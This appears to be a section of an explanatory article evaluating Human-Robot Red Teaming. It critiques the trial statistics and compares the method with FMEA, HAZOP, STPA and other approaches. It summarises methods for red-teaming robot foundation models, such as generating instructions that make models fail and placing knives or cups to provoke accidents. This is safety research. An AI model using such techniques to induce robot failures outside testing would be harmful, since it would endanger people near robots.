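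### From detection to report

During the task, the robot uses detectors to look for the hazards on its list. Sheetz and colleagues used two kinds: one that finds patches of a given colour, and YOLO, a widely used program that recognises objects in camera images. The robot continues its task unless a detector finds a hazard, in which case the action-utility model ranks the responses and the robot carries out the best one. Even a hazard with a low score gets a response, though it may be a mild one.

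The robot then has to tell someone about its response. Some responses in the trials already did this. iMETRO asked for help when the sample fell out of its reach, and Valkyrie asked for supervision when it might have hit a table. A robot that slows down or aborts also needs to explain why, or it will look broken.

The hazard condition already contains most of what the robot would report. For the hand near the kettle, the robot could announce that there is a hand by the spout, that it might scald someone, that it has stopped pouring and that it will continue when the hand is gone. If it announced only "risk 18", the person would have to guess all of this. The numbers belong in a log, where an engineer can later compare the estimates with what happened.

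### Hazards that never get a score

The robot can score a hazard and choose a response only if its detector finds the hazard first. According to the Ministry of Defence guidance, assessors can likewise apply its matrix only once they have a list of safety issues. If the robot's camera misses a person, that hazard isn't in the state, and the robot takes the maximum risk over only the hazards that are. The missed hazard gets no risk score, and the robot carries on at full speed with nothing to report.

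In the robot trials, the lighting changed how colours looked to the camera, and the colour detector missed hazards. The scoring could not have made up for this. Lowering the threshold from 40 to 20 would only make the robot stricter about the hazards it finds. The formulas also have no term for how often a detector fails, so a severity of 100 produces the same score whether the detector is perfect or misses half the time.

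A hazard that nobody wrote down has no detector, so it never gets a score. The robot gives no warning about it, and a person nearby may take the silence to mean that the area is safe. It would be more accurate for the robot to list what it checked for and did not find, such as people, pets or liquid on the floor.

Some misses are predictable, and the team can treat the conditions that cause them as hazards. Poor light, for example, is easy to measure. Its hazard condition would have a light sensor as the detector, a missed person as the consequence, and a severity as high as that of hitting a person. When the kitchen is too dark for the camera, the robot can then score the hazard, stop, and ask someone to turn on the light.

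## Testing whether the session made the robot safer

Sheetz and colleagues tested the results of their sessions in software by giving the revised models to a planner and counting how many of 400 tasks it could solve. They also ran 12 robot trials, in which they put hazards in front of iMETRO and Valkyrie and recorded what each robot did. Most of the evidence for HRRT therefore concerns plans that no robot carried out.

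### The planning tests

The researchers ran five rounds of HRRT in each of the eight settings and generated 50 planning tasks for each. Every task began with a random selection of failures. For instance, a task in the lunar habitat might start with an air leak and a broken radio, and the planner would have to find a sequence of actions that dealt with both and reached the goal.

| Setting | Tasks solved out of 50 |
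|---|---|
| Home assembly and repairs | 50 |
| Lunar habitat | 49 |
| Vehicle maintenance | 47 |
| International travel | 46 |
| House cleaning | 44 |
| Mars science team | 43 |
| AI Captain | 39 |
| Nuclear warfare | 32 |
| **All settings** | **350 of 400 (87.5%)** |

Chance can't plausibly explain the gap between the first row and the nuclear setting, in which a robot protects people from a missile attack. Sheetz and colleagues attribute the failures to the settings' complexity and suggest that more rounds would fill in what the models lacked. They could have tested this by running more rounds in the nuclear setting, but the only longer session they reported was for the Mars team. Some of the unsolved tasks may also have had no solution. If a random draw produces a missile in flight, no shelter and no working radio, a planner that reports failure is correct.

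The researchers looked up the failures in outside documents, including NASA's list of the hazards of human spaceflight and an infographic on nuclear weapons from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. This is fairer than letting the team write its own test. But the blue team's ChatGPT may well have been trained on the same documents, which would make the test less independent than it looks.

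A planner also can't account for a failure unless the planning file has a predicate for it. Before a task could start with a broken radio, someone had to add "radio broken" to the model or match it to an existing predicate. The tests therefore measured how well a model handles failures it can represent, not whether the team had found any unknown unknowns. A success meant only that the planner found a plan that reached the goal according to the model, so a file could have scored well even if it wrongly listed clean air as an effect of checking the air.

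### Six models, one score

The 350 successes combine results from all six versions of the model in each setting, from the minimal *M*⁰ to *M*⁵. Sheetz and colleagues report only one total per setting, and they don't explain how they got a single score out of 50 from six versions and 50 tasks.

If a task counted as solved when any version solved it, the total is at least as high as the best single version's score. Some of the successes could then have come from an early model with few preconditions, using plans that a later model would have ruled out. If the total is an average over the versions, the last one probably did better than 87.5%, because the researchers found that each round made the models better at handling failures. An engineer who wants to install *M*⁵ on a robot needs the score of *M*⁵ alone.

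The improvement from round to round is better evidence for HRRT than the total, because it comes from comparing models before and after some of the work. But *M*⁰ was nearly empty by design, so almost any sensible additions would have raised its score. The rise shows that the sessions added something the planner could use, but not that they added more than an engineer with a checklist would have in the same time.

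### Levels and rounds in the Mars setting

Sheetz and colleagues ran a longer session for the Mars science team, a group of robots that do experiments on Mars and report to ground control. They completed ten rounds and saved the model after each of the three levels in every round, which gave them 30 models to test on 200 randomised planning tasks.

They found that each level improved on the one before it, and took this as support for including all three in every round. But each level added between two and five changes, so a model saved after level 4 had more changes than one saved after level 2. Any further changes might have helped, whichever questions had prompted them. The comparison also doesn't show what a session without level 4 would have produced. The model saved after level 3 in the fifth round, for example, already contained the level 4 changes from the first four rounds.

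A stricter experiment would run two kinds of session from the same starting model, allowing the same number of changes in each. One would go through levels 2, 3 and 4 as usual, and the other would repeat level 2 three times. If the first produced a clearly better model, the improvement over the second would be due to levels 3 and 4. Each kind of session would have to be run several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

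The success rate levelled off at about the sixth round, when the suggestions had begun to repeat. Sheetz and colleagues expect this point to vary with the complexity of the environment and with what the team knows. This was one session about Mars, so a team working on a kitchen robot may need more or fewer rounds.

The tests could have made the curve flatten, because a set of planning tasks contains a limited number of possible failures. Once a model can handle those, finding another hazard no longer raises its score. For example, if the team discovers in round eight that dust can jam a robot's wheel, but none of the 200 tasks involves dust, the model improves while its success rate stays the same.

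### The robot trials

In the robot trials, the action-utility models chose the responses, so the results don't show whether the planning files were any good.

iMETRO stowed its sample in seven trials and Valkyrie handed over its tool in five, and the researchers presented different hazards in each trial. They recorded whether the robot identified the hazard and took a suitable action, and whether it did the task safely. iMETRO succeeded in all seven trials and Valkyrie in three of five.

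Valkyrie failed twice, both times because the lighting caused its colour detector to miss a hazard. Whenever either robot detected a hazard, it responded suitably. The problem was therefore more with the detector than with the choice of responses, although a well-chosen response doesn't help a person the robot fails to detect.

### How much twelve trials can show

Three successes in five is 60%, but another five trials could easily have given a different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard formula, gives the range of underlying success rates that fit a result reasonably well. For a proportion *p* in *n* trials, the interval is

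(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 5, this is (0.984 ± 0.576) ÷ 1.768, or roughly 23% to 88%.

| Robot | Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| iMETRO | 7 of 7 | 100% | 65% to 100% |
| Valkyrie | 3 of 5 | 60% | 23% to 88% |
| Both | 10 of 12 | 83% | 55% to 95% |

Valkyrie's result is consistent with a robot that handles anywhere from fewer than one in four hazards to nearly nine in ten. iMETRO had no failures, but its true failure rate could still be one in three. The researchers would need about 380 trials without a failure to raise the lower end of the interval to 99%.

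The trials also don't show that iMETRO was more reliable than Valkyrie. Both failures occurred in Valkyrie's five trials, but if the robots were equally reliable and two of the twelve trials failed, the chance of this happening would be (5 × 4) ÷ (12 × 11), or about 15%.

The intervals may still be too narrow. The formula treats the trials as independent samples of the conditions the robot will meet, but the researchers chose the hazards, and Valkyrie's two failures are arguably one fault that showed up twice. Depending on the lighting, that fault could occur every time in one house and never in another.

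In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested robots on a much larger scale. They studied controllers that learn by imitating demonstrations, and observed that changes in lighting, distracting objects or the position of an object can easily make them fail. Their software predicts how far a given change will lower the success rate. They checked these predictions in more than 500 trials on real hardware under twelve unusual conditions, an average of over 40 per condition. The predicted and actual success rates differed by less than 19 percentage points on average. An error of that size is large, since a prediction of 70% could mean 51% or 89%, but they could measure it because they had made numerical predictions before the trials.

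An HRRT team could borrow that habit by having the red team write down, before the trials, which hazards it expects the robot to miss and under what lighting. A red team that predicted that colour detection would fail under a yellow lamp would have shown more skill than one that explained the failure afterwards.

### Questions the trials left open

Before the robot trials began, the researchers had defined the hazards, built detectors for them and trained the response software on them. The trials therefore tested how a robot responds to known hazards, whereas the session is meant to find hazards that nobody has listed. Sheetz and colleagues call for further work on hazard identification, but their reason is that the detectors missed some of the known hazards.

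No robot ran without the benefit of HRRT, either, so the trials have no baseline for comparison. Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) did include a baseline when they tested a robot arm in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*. Their software bends and stretches a digital model of an object until a trained controller can no longer handle it. With a real arm, the success rate fell from 90% to as low as 22.5% on the altered shapes. They then retrained the controller on individual problem shapes, which brought success back to as much as 90%. The retrained controller still performed as well on the original object.

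That last check matters for HRRT because a safety fix can ruin the ordinary task. Under the same design, the tea-making robot would make tea with the old model and with the revised one, in identical conditions, sometimes with a dummy hand above the mug and sometimes without. A robot that avoided spills by never pouring would do well in the trials with the hand but fail in those without it.

Sheetz and colleagues give one success rate for each robot and no separate count of false alarms. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025), a set of tests for robots that plan with language-and-image models, separates misses, where the robot takes a hazardous scene to be hazard-free, from false alarms, where it reports a hazard in a hazard-free scene. Without hazard-free scenes, a robot that always stops would get a perfect score. The benchmark also records cases where the robot recognises a hazard but still acts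 unsafely, which a combined score would hide.

The study also doesn't compare the sessions with another use of the same effort. No second team spent equal time examining the same setting with an established hazard analysis. An easier comparison would be to have one researcher ask ChatGPT what the model is missing, as many times as the sessions did. If that worked as well, the levels and the scripted questions would add nothing.

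The blue human was one of the researchers, which is understandable in a first trial. But that person knew what the method was supposed to achieve and may have chosen better changes than a newcomer would. No team of outside experts examined the finished models for what they still lacked.

Sheetz and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They want to recruit independent experts, repeat the robot trials after successive rounds, and cover more settings with more tasks in each. Repeating the trials would supply the missing "before" measurement. They also write that telling safe conditions from unsafe ones needs more research. They conclude that the method is feasible and "deserves further study and broader application". The results support further study, but broader application would be easier to justify with evidence that a session finds hazards other teams would miss.

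### Planting faults

One way to get such evidence is to hide faults in a model and see whether the team finds them during the session. Someone outside both teams plants the faults in a working model and keeps a sealed list of them. For the tea-making robot, this person could delete the precondition "hands clear of the mug", write that pouring always leaves the counter dry, or add a rule that the kettle can't be both hot and empty. The session runs as usual, and afterwards the organiser compares the team's findings with the list and, before the robot uses the model, repairs every planted fault that the team missed.

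The faults have to look ordinary. *SayDo* (2026) tests AI models that control robots, and its eleven tasks are a useful pattern even though they test a robot's behaviour rather than a session. Six take place in a laboratory and five in a family kitchen. The instructions are always harmless and use the words a busy colleague or relative might use. The danger comes from something in the scene, and the instruction never contains the clue to it. The clue may be on a label, in the laboratory's records, in how objects are arranged, or in something the robot has just done. Objects carry warning labels only where they would in real life. In one task, the robot has caused a spill during an earlier job, and the test is whether it stops and reports the spill.

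An organiser who planted faults this way would leave the bottle of bleach where a family might leave it, because the team would know that a bottle in the middle of an empty floor was part of a test.

The team can also use planted faults to estimate roughly how many real faults remain. Suppose it finds 6 of 10 planted faults and 18 real ones. If it's equally good at finding both kinds, the 18 are 60% of the real faults, so there are 18 ÷ 0.6 = 30 in all and 12 are still in the model. This estimate is imprecise because ten planted faults are a small sample. The Wilson interval for 6 of 10 runs from about 31% to 83%, which gives a range of about 22 to 58 real faults.

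The assumption that planted and real faults are equally hard to find is also doubtful. Somebody had to think of each planted fault, and a fault that occurs to one engineer is more likely to occur to another. A team can find all ten planted faults and still miss a hazard that none of the engineers would have thought of. A low score is more informative, because a team that overlooks half of the planted faults has not examined the model thoroughly.

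### Independent lists and incident records

A team can also compare its findings with a hazard list that other people made for the same task. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) formalises 146 written requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed, a task in which the robot touches a person throughout. Earlier work derived these requirements from the task's hazards, which come from the user's behaviour, the limits of the robot's sensing, the state of the garment, the space around the person, the signals between person and robot, and the forces between them.

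An HRRT team could hold its own session on the dressing robot without seeing the list, then count how many of the hazards behind those requirements it had found. The kinds of hazard it missed would show where the session was weak. If the team found nearly all the hazards from force but hardly any from the user's behaviour, more questions about motors would do little good, and the team would probably need someone who has helped another person put on a coat.

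The outside list is also incomplete, so if the team reports a hazard that isn't on it, someone has to judge whether the hazard is real before counting it for or against the team.

An advantage of incident records is that they describe events that really happened. For a kitchen robot, the organiser could collect reports of scalds, falls and poisonings at home, and check whether the finished model can represent what went wrong in each. For example, if a toddler pulled a kettle down by its cord, the model would need some way to represent the cord.

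Accident reports are also good material for the session, but the organiser has to hold some back, because a report the team has read can't test what the team would have found without it. A simple rule is to give the team the reports up to a certain date and use the later ones for the test. If a language model takes part, the later reports should also be newer than its training data.

Records also have gaps. People report serious burns far more often than near misses, and a new kind of robot has no history. For example, decades of reports about kettles contain nothing about a robot arm that freezes while pouring.

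### What two separate teams can estimate

Two teams that work separately can estimate how many hazards neither has found. Suppose one team lists 20 hazards, the other lists 15, and 10 are on both lists. Together they have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different hazards.

The second team found 10 of the first team's 20, or half. If it finds half of all hazards, its own 15 must be half of the total, which makes 30. In general, the estimate is

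*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers that each team found and *m* is the number that both found. Here, *N* = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30, so about 5 hazards remain unfound. Ecologists use the same sum to count fish: they mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch carry a mark.

Several assumptions have to hold before the answer means anything:

- **Same subject.** Both teams examined the same robot, task and room, and nothing changed in between.
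- **No contact.** Finding a hazard did not make the other team more or less likely to find it, so the teams did not talk, share notes or work from the same checklist.
- **Equal difficulty.** No hazard was much easier to find than another.
- **Correct matching.** Whoever compared the lists recognised when two entries described the same hazard.

Matching hazards between the lists is the easiest part to get wrong. If the person comparing the lists treats "hand near mug" and "someone reaches for cup" as different hazards, and makes another mistake like it, the overlap drops from 10 to 8. The estimate rises to 20 × 15 ÷ 8 = 37.5, the count of apparently different hazards rises to 27, and about 10 seem to remain instead of 5. Even with perfect matching, lists this short give a wide range. The usual approximation puts the total between the 25 already found and about 36.

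The estimate tends to be too low because some hazards in a kitchen are easier to find than others. Both teams will list obvious ones, such as boiling water, which increases the overlap and makes each team look more thorough than it is. Suppose the kitchen in the example had, besides its 30 hazards, another 20 that nobody on either team could have thought of. The teams' lists, the overlap and the estimate would stay the same, but 25 hazards would remain unfound instead of 5. It's therefore safer to treat the estimate as a minimum. The estimate also doesn't measure severity, so the five missing hazards could all be minor, such as stubbed toes, or could include a child drinking bleach.

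Two teams that both relied on ChatGPT would probably miss the hazards it misses, so the teams should differ in their people and preferably in their software and method. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes how researchers used two hazard analysis methods on a robot that supports patients during breast screening. They judged that the combination revealed hazards that either method alone would probably have missed. Many of the risks came from people doing something reasonable at an unsafe moment, with no faulty component involved. The researchers also counted harm that isn't physical, which a team thinking only about collisions might omit.

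However, the estimate is less reliable when the teams use different methods. If one team looks mainly for mechanical faults and the other for human behaviour, their lists will overlap very little even if each team finds nearly everything it looks for, and the estimate will be far too high. An organiser who mainly wants to find hazards should make the teams as different as possible and put less trust in the estimate.

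### Why a team can run out of ideas before it runs out of hazards

The two-team example also shows why saturation is weak evidence that a search is complete. The first team could have kept listing the same 20 hazards for another ten rounds. Based on its own results, its search seemed finished, but the second team then named five hazards it had missed.

Suppose that a kitchen has 30 hazards but that a team, given its experience, could only ever think of 20 of them. In each round, it has a one-in-four chance of mentioning each of those 20 that it hasn't mentioned yet. After *k* rounds, the expected number it has found is

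20 × (1 − 0.75ᵏ).

The first round produces 5 new hazards, the sixth about 1, and the tenth fewer than half a hazard on average. After ten rounds, the total is close to 19 and the curve is nearly flat. A team that could think of all 30 hazards at the same rate would produce a curve of the same shape, but 50% higher. Someone who saw only one of the curves couldn't tell which team produced it, because the hazards a team can't imagine don't affect when its curve flattens.

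The repetition at round six of the Mars session could have come from the limits of any of three participants: ChatGPT, the scripted chatbot or the researcher who chose among the answers. Sheetz and colleagues don't report giving the finished model to new people, which would have helped to show whether the team had found most of the hazards in the setting or was running out of ideas.

As of October 2026, no group other than the one that invented HRRT appears to have published a replication of it or an account of using it on its own robot, so all the measured results come from that group. Majumdar and Goel and their colleagues also red team robots, but they test trained controllers by changing the robots' surroundings or the objects they handle, and don't have people question a planner's model. A second group could start cheaply by rerunning the Mars session with a current language model, a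 blue human who had no part in the original study, and a set of failures that person hadn't seen.

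## Combining the session with other ways of finding hazards

A red-team session can find only the hazards its members think of, on their own or when prompted by the session's questions. Other methods start from the robot's parts, its commands or a simulated person, so they can reveal hazards that the session misses. To compare them, suppose a wheeled household robot carries an open mug of hot water from the kitchen to a bedroom at half a metre per second while a child plays in the hallway. The robot's model has the action "carry the mug to the bedroom", whose preconditions are that the robot is holding the mug and the hallway is clear.

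### Starting from parts that fail

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a list of the robot's components. For each one, engineers write down how it could fail, what the failure would do to the robot and people nearby, and how anyone would notice. They then decide what to change. For the hot-water robot, one entry might cover the rubber pads on the gripper. If the pads wear smooth, the mug could slip and scald the child, so the engineers might add a slip sensor or set a date for replacing the pads.

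Many teams also rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the ratings. Like the robot's own risk scores, the product can be low for a failure that causes serious injury but rarely happens.

FMEA tends to miss accidents in which every part works. If the child runs out and the robot brakes hard, the camera, software and brakes have all worked correctly, but the water still spills. Engineers also usually consider one failure at a time, so they can overlook two failures that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, places a version of FMEA that adds criticality ratings late in development and says it focuses more on reliability. A red-teaming session can happen much earlier, because a team can question a model with four predicates long before it chooses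 a gripper.

### Asking how a condition could deviate

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which chemical engineers developed in the 1970s, starts from what is supposed to happen. Participants take a quantity such as temperature, combine it with a guide word such as "more", and discuss what would cause that deviation, what it would lead to and what would prevent it.

The result depends heavily on which quantities the team examines. Guiochet takes them from Unified Modeling Language (UML) diagrams, a standard notation for describing software and systems. The diagrams show the robot's purpose, its operating modes, and the messages it exchanges with people. They also include preconditions much like those in an HRRT model, so a team can apply the guide words directly to its own list of preconditions. For the hot-water robot, this might produce the following lines.

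| Condition or quantity | Guide word | Deviation | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway clear | Other than | The robot judges the hallway clear while the child is in it | It hits the child |
| Hallway clear | Late | The robot detects the child only when she is close | It brakes hard and spills the water |
| Hallway clear | Part of | The robot checks the hallway but not the open doorways | The child runs out in front of it |
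| Braking force | More | The robot brakes harder than intended | The water slops over the rim |

Guiochet reports using the method on three robots, including MIRAS, a robotic walker that helps patients stand up, walk and sit down. The standing-up task alone had nine conditions, and applying six guide words to each gave 54 possible deviations. One precondition was that the battery had enough charge. If the robot started with too little charge and stopped halfway, the patient could fall, so the analyst recommended relying on the lowest estimate of the remaining charge.

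In the three projects, the analysts considered 993 to 2,520 deviations per robot in the task descriptions and message diagrams, and ended with lists of 16 to 28 hazards. Each study took less than half a month of one person's work, although other experts had to check the diagrams and results.

For MIRAS, Guiochet also compared HAZOP-UML with a preliminary hazard analysis, an early workshop in which a safety analyst and robotics experts listed hazards. The workshop identified six of the final 16 hazards, and HAZOP-UML found all 16. The workshop missed, for example, the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency. This comparison is useful evidence for working through conditions systematically, but it concerns one robot and comes from the laboratory that developed HAZOP-UML.

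The diagrams don't explicitly include surroundings such as the light level, which Guiochet acknowledges as an open problem. A bright hallway and a dark one would therefore produce the same table, even though poor lighting made Valkyrie's colour detector fail. HAZOP-UML also leaves out general machine hazards such as electrocution, which other standards already cover.

### Looking for unsafe commands when nothing has broken

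Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method behind the language-model tool that Tetteh and colleagues built, starts from the losses people want to prevent. The analyst draws a diagram showing who or what controls the robot, the commands, and the information that comes back. For each command, the analyst considers four ways it could be unsafe, then looks for reasons the controller might give it.

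The hot-water robot's "brake" command can be unsafe in these ways:

- The robot doesn't brake, and it hits the child.
- It brakes hard with an open mug in its gripper, and the water scalds her.
- It brakes too late to avoid her.
- It releases the brake too soon and moves off while she is still beside the wheels.

The analyst then asks why the robot would brake hard while carrying hot water. Perhaps the wheel controller receives the distance to the child but no information about what is in the gripper. No component has failed, so an FMEA could easily miss the problem. The engineers can fix it by sending that information to the wheel controller and limiting how hard the robot brakes when the mug is full.

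Guiochet objects that STPA does not model whole scenarios and that it represents users as controllers, which he finds unclear for contact between people and robots. He is arguing for his own method, but the objection applies to the child, who gives the robot no commands. An analyst could therefore leave her out of the diagram and miss what she might do. STPA by itself also does not estimate how often an accident would happen.

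### What the safety standards require

Safety standards limit manufacturers' choice of methods by setting out what a risk assessment has to cover. Under ISO 12100:2010, a general standard for machinery, designers define the limits of a machine's use, identify hazards, estimate the risks and decide whether to reduce them. The assessment includes reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the designer didn't intend but that can result from predictable human behaviour. For example, an owner might fill the mug to the brim, or someone might take it while the robot is still moving.

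Designers estimate risk from the severity of the harm and its probability. They base the probability on how much people are exposed to the hazard, how likely the hazardous event is, and whether people could avoid or limit the harm. For the hot-water robot, the team would ask separately how often the child is in the hallway, how often the robot spills, and whether she could get out of the way. Separate answers would also have made the likelihoods for Valkyrie and iMETRO easier to interpret.

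ISO 12100 also ranks remedies. Designers should first change the design to remove or reduce the hazard, then add safeguards, and only then rely on instructions and warnings. For example, a mug with a locking lid would prevent most spills without a braking rule.

ISO 13482:2014 applies this kind of risk assessment to personal care robots, including mobile servants in the home. It draws attention to wrong decisions by the robot's software and unexpected movements by people and animals. Neither standard requires a red-team session. Guiochet found that the robot standards he reviewed, including ISO 13482, recommended ordinary risk management but gave no specific guidance on analysis techniques. A manufacturer should check that these editions are still current before relying on them for certification.

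### Simulating people who behave dangerously

*Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) automates part of the search for human error. Its simulated worker fetches parts for a robot arm, while a mobile robot carries finished parts away. The worker can walk to the other station, pick up a part, put it down or wait. Six steps with four choices each give 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences. Trying five values for each of three details, such as walking speed, would raise the number to 512,000.

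The software first removes impossible sequences, such as putting down a part before picking it up, which leaves 266. It then simulates sequences close to the correct procedure first, on the assumption that a worker is more likely to skip a step or swap two than to behave erratically throughout. Finally, it adjusts details such as walking speed in the riskiest sequences to make them more dangerous.

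The researchers built safety flaws into the workplace so that the searches would have hazards to find. With 500 simulation runs, the guided search found 34 hazardous sequences on average, compared with 26.7 for a random search. With 300 runs, the averages were 16.9 and 17.2, so guidance did not increase the number found, although the sequences it found were closer to normal behaviour. Another version, which chose sequences at random but favoured riskier ones, did worse than pure random search with both 300 and 500 runs. Many of the sequences could lead to the same accident, so these averages are not counts of separate hazards.

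For the hot-water robot, engineers could simulate the child running, stopping, crouching or reaching for the mug, and vary her speed and height. But they would have to change the risk measure. Huck and colleagues assign zero risk when the robot moves below a chosen speed, typically 25 centimetres per second, and otherwise score its distance from the person or the force of a collision. If the robot stops without touching the child but the water keeps moving forward and scalds her, the collision score is zero. A child also has no correct work procedure, so the engineers would need another way to decide which behaviours to try first.

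An earlier design, described in *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (Huck et al., 2021), needed less guidance of this kind. It rewarded a simulated person for high-risk behaviour, so the software learned to provoke unsafe situations. Either kind of search can show that an accident is possible in the simulator, but not that the robot is safe. For example, the simulated worker in Huck and colleagues' study couldn't stray from the expected walking path. They recommend using simulation in addition to existing hazard analysis.

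### Changing the instruction or the scene

In some robots, a trained network turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements, so an HRRT team has no planning file to revise. Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024) tested such robots in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*. They gave GPT-4o a picture of the robot's surroundings and had it write varied instructions for a task the robot had learned. A simulator checked whether the robot succeeded. They then gave GPT-4o the instructions that had caused failures as examples, and it wrote more like them.

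On CALVIN, a set of 27 tasks, one robot model succeeded about 90% of the time with the original instructions and 53% with the generated ones. On another set of tasks, RLBench, its success rate fell from 79% to 3%. Karnik and colleagues suspect that the second drop was so large because RLBench's training instructions followed a template. A much larger model, OpenVLA, picked up a drink can in 76% of trials with the original instruction and 30.8% with the generated ones. One robot always failed to open a drawer when told to "Grip the handle gently and pull it towards yourself."

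Most of these results concern failed tasks, and some failures, such as not opening a drawer, harm nobody. Karnik and colleagues also show examples of robots knocking objects off a table after harmless instructions, but they don't report how often this happened. For the hot-water robot, the software might compare how the robot responds to "Take this to Grandma" and "Carry the steaming cup down the hall without delay." This could show that the robot moves the mug differently, but it wouldn't reveal a danger to the child unless the simulator included her.

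*RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes the scene but not the robot's instruction. People choose a dangerous object and define the accident to look for, such as the robot grasping a knife. The software uses the robot's movements in safe runs to place the object where the gripper is likely to go. If the accident doesn't happen, the software moves the object closer and tries again. The method caused the chosen accidents in 64.9% to 95.5% of trials, depending on which of six robot models was tested. These figures don't estimate how often such accidents would happen in ordinary homes, because the software arranged the scenes to cause them.

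The models that were better at their tasks had more accidents. An improved version of OpenVLA succeeded in 97.1% of ordinary trials, compared with 76.5% for the original, but the accident rate rose from 64.9% to 90.5%. This may be because a robot that rarely reaches a mug has few chances to spill it. In a small test with real robot arms, knives and cups that the researchers placed caused accidents in over 80% of trials.

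Zhang and colleagues then used the simulated accidents to train a monitor that stops the robot when it detects danger. On tasks from its training, the monitor cut the accident rate from 90.9% to 31.4%. On new tasks, the rate fell from 98.3% to 46.7%, and success on ordinary runs fell by 10 percentage points. An HRRT team could use the method to find where in the hallway a toy or a child's hand would be most dangerous, but the team would still have to think of the toy first.

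*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) describes software that searches for many different scenes in which a robot fails, instead of repeatedly finding the same weakness. This software and the simpler search methods it was compared with found hundreds of scenes in which models failed despite nearly perfect scores on the standard version of the tasks. Further training on such scenes made the models more robust but slightly less successful on the original tasks.

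### Combining the properties of people, objects and places

*ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from a request to deliver hot soup while a child is playing, which is very close to the running example. The software picks out the important words and looks up each one in a set of rules written by experts. The entry for "child" gives a height of 80 to 120 centimetres and the ability to accelerate sideways at more than 2 metres per second squared. A language model must then describe an accident that depends on up to three such factors acting together.

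For the soup, it described a robot that stops suddenly to avoid the child and scalds her with spilled soup. The software then combines this scenario with the robot's specifications and relevant parts of ISO 13482 to write a safety requirement, which in this case limits how hard the robot may brake while carrying something hot.

A calculation shows how this limit affects the hot-water robot. When a mug of radius *r* slows down at a rate *a*, the water at its front edge rises by about *ra*/*g*, where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared, and sloshing can roughly double the rise. The robot's stopping distance from speed *v* is *v*²/(2*a*). These are the results for a mug with a 4-centimetre radius.

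| Speed | Braking rate | Rise with sloshing | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 2 m/s² | 1.6 cm | 6 cm |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s² | 0.4 cm | 25 cm |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.5 m/s² | 0.4 cm | 6 cm |

If the water is 1 centimetre below the rim, hard braking spills it. Gentle braking keeps it in the mug, but the robot travels four times as far before stopping and may hit the child. Halving the speed before the robot reaches the hallway solves both problems and is the kind of earlier decision Kuipers recommends. The requirement to brake gently is safe only with a matching speed limit, so the team has to add one.

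The researchers expanded 48 starting situations into 365 accident scenarios. Three people with technical backgrounds in safety-critical systems then rated a sample of 108 scenarios without knowing which method had produced them. ARGOS scored 7.26 out of 10 for uncovering rare or hidden risks, compared with 6.43 for the same language model with an ordinary prompt and 5.29 with a prompt to reason step by step. In one hot-water case, the step-by-step version gave variations on the danger of slipping six times. A language model used as a judge gave higher scores overall and rated the step-by-step answers above the ordinary ones, so a team should have people rate the scenarios.

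ARGOS is limited, particularly for finding unknown unknowns, because its instructions forbid the language model to introduce any object, event or condition that the starting situation doesn't mention or the task doesn't require. Chen and colleagues included this rule, a closed-world assumption, to keep the scenarios realistic. If the request mentions soup and a child, the software can't generate a scenario with a dog asleep across the doorway. It is therefore better for combining hazards already on the list than for adding new ones.

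### Marking hazards in a camera image

A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, can identify possible hazards from images of the room. In *LLM-Supported Safety Annotation in High-Risk Environments* (Eskandari, Indukuri and colleagues, 2025), a robot used one to mark possible hazards in a virtual world, and people viewed the marks through a virtual-reality headset. They were highly satisfied and found the hazards clearly communicated, but they trusted the system only moderately.

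Satisfaction doesn't show how many hazards the software missed or how many of its marks were false alarms.

In the hallway, the software might mark the child, the mug and a toy on the floor, which could help a team notice something it had left out of the model. But the software can't detect a child behind a closed door, and a picture may not show whether the water is hot. It also marks only what is there when the camera takes the picture, while many accidents depend on what someone does next.

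### How the methods compare

The table compares the methods as a team might use them on the hot-water robot. Most entries are judgements based on how the methods work, because few researchers have measured these differences.

| Method | Can it find something nobody modelled? | What does it cover? | Would a repeat agree? | Labour | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRRT session | Yes, if someone thinks of it | Whatever the questions reach | Partly, since people and chatbots vary | Several people, over several rounds | Revised model |
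| FMEA | Rarely | Every listed part | Mostly, with the same parts list | Grows with the number of parts | Failures and remedies |
| HAZOP | Sometimes, during discussion | Every chosen condition with every guide word | The questions would, but the answers may not | Under half a month in Guiochet's projects | Hazards and recommendations |
| STPA | Sometimes, when tracing causes | Every command in the diagram | The questions would, but the causes may not | An analyst with access to the engineers | Unsafe commands and limits on them |
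| Simulated people | Only behaviour the simulator allows | As much as the number of runs permits | Yes, with identical settings | High at first, if no simulator exists | Accidents that engineers can replay |
| Embodied Red Teaming | New wording, but no new objects | Varied instructions for known tasks | Partly, since the wording varies | Mostly computer time | Instructions that cause failures |
| RedVLA | Only new positions for chosen objects | Chosen accidents | Mostly, in the same simulator | People define the accidents first | Dangerous scenes |
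| ARGOS | Rarely, because of its closed-world rule | Combinations of up to three factors | Partly, since the text varies | Experts write the rules once | Scenarios and requirements |
| Hazard marking | Yes, if it is visible | The current view | Unknown | Low, apart from checking the marks | Marks on a scene |

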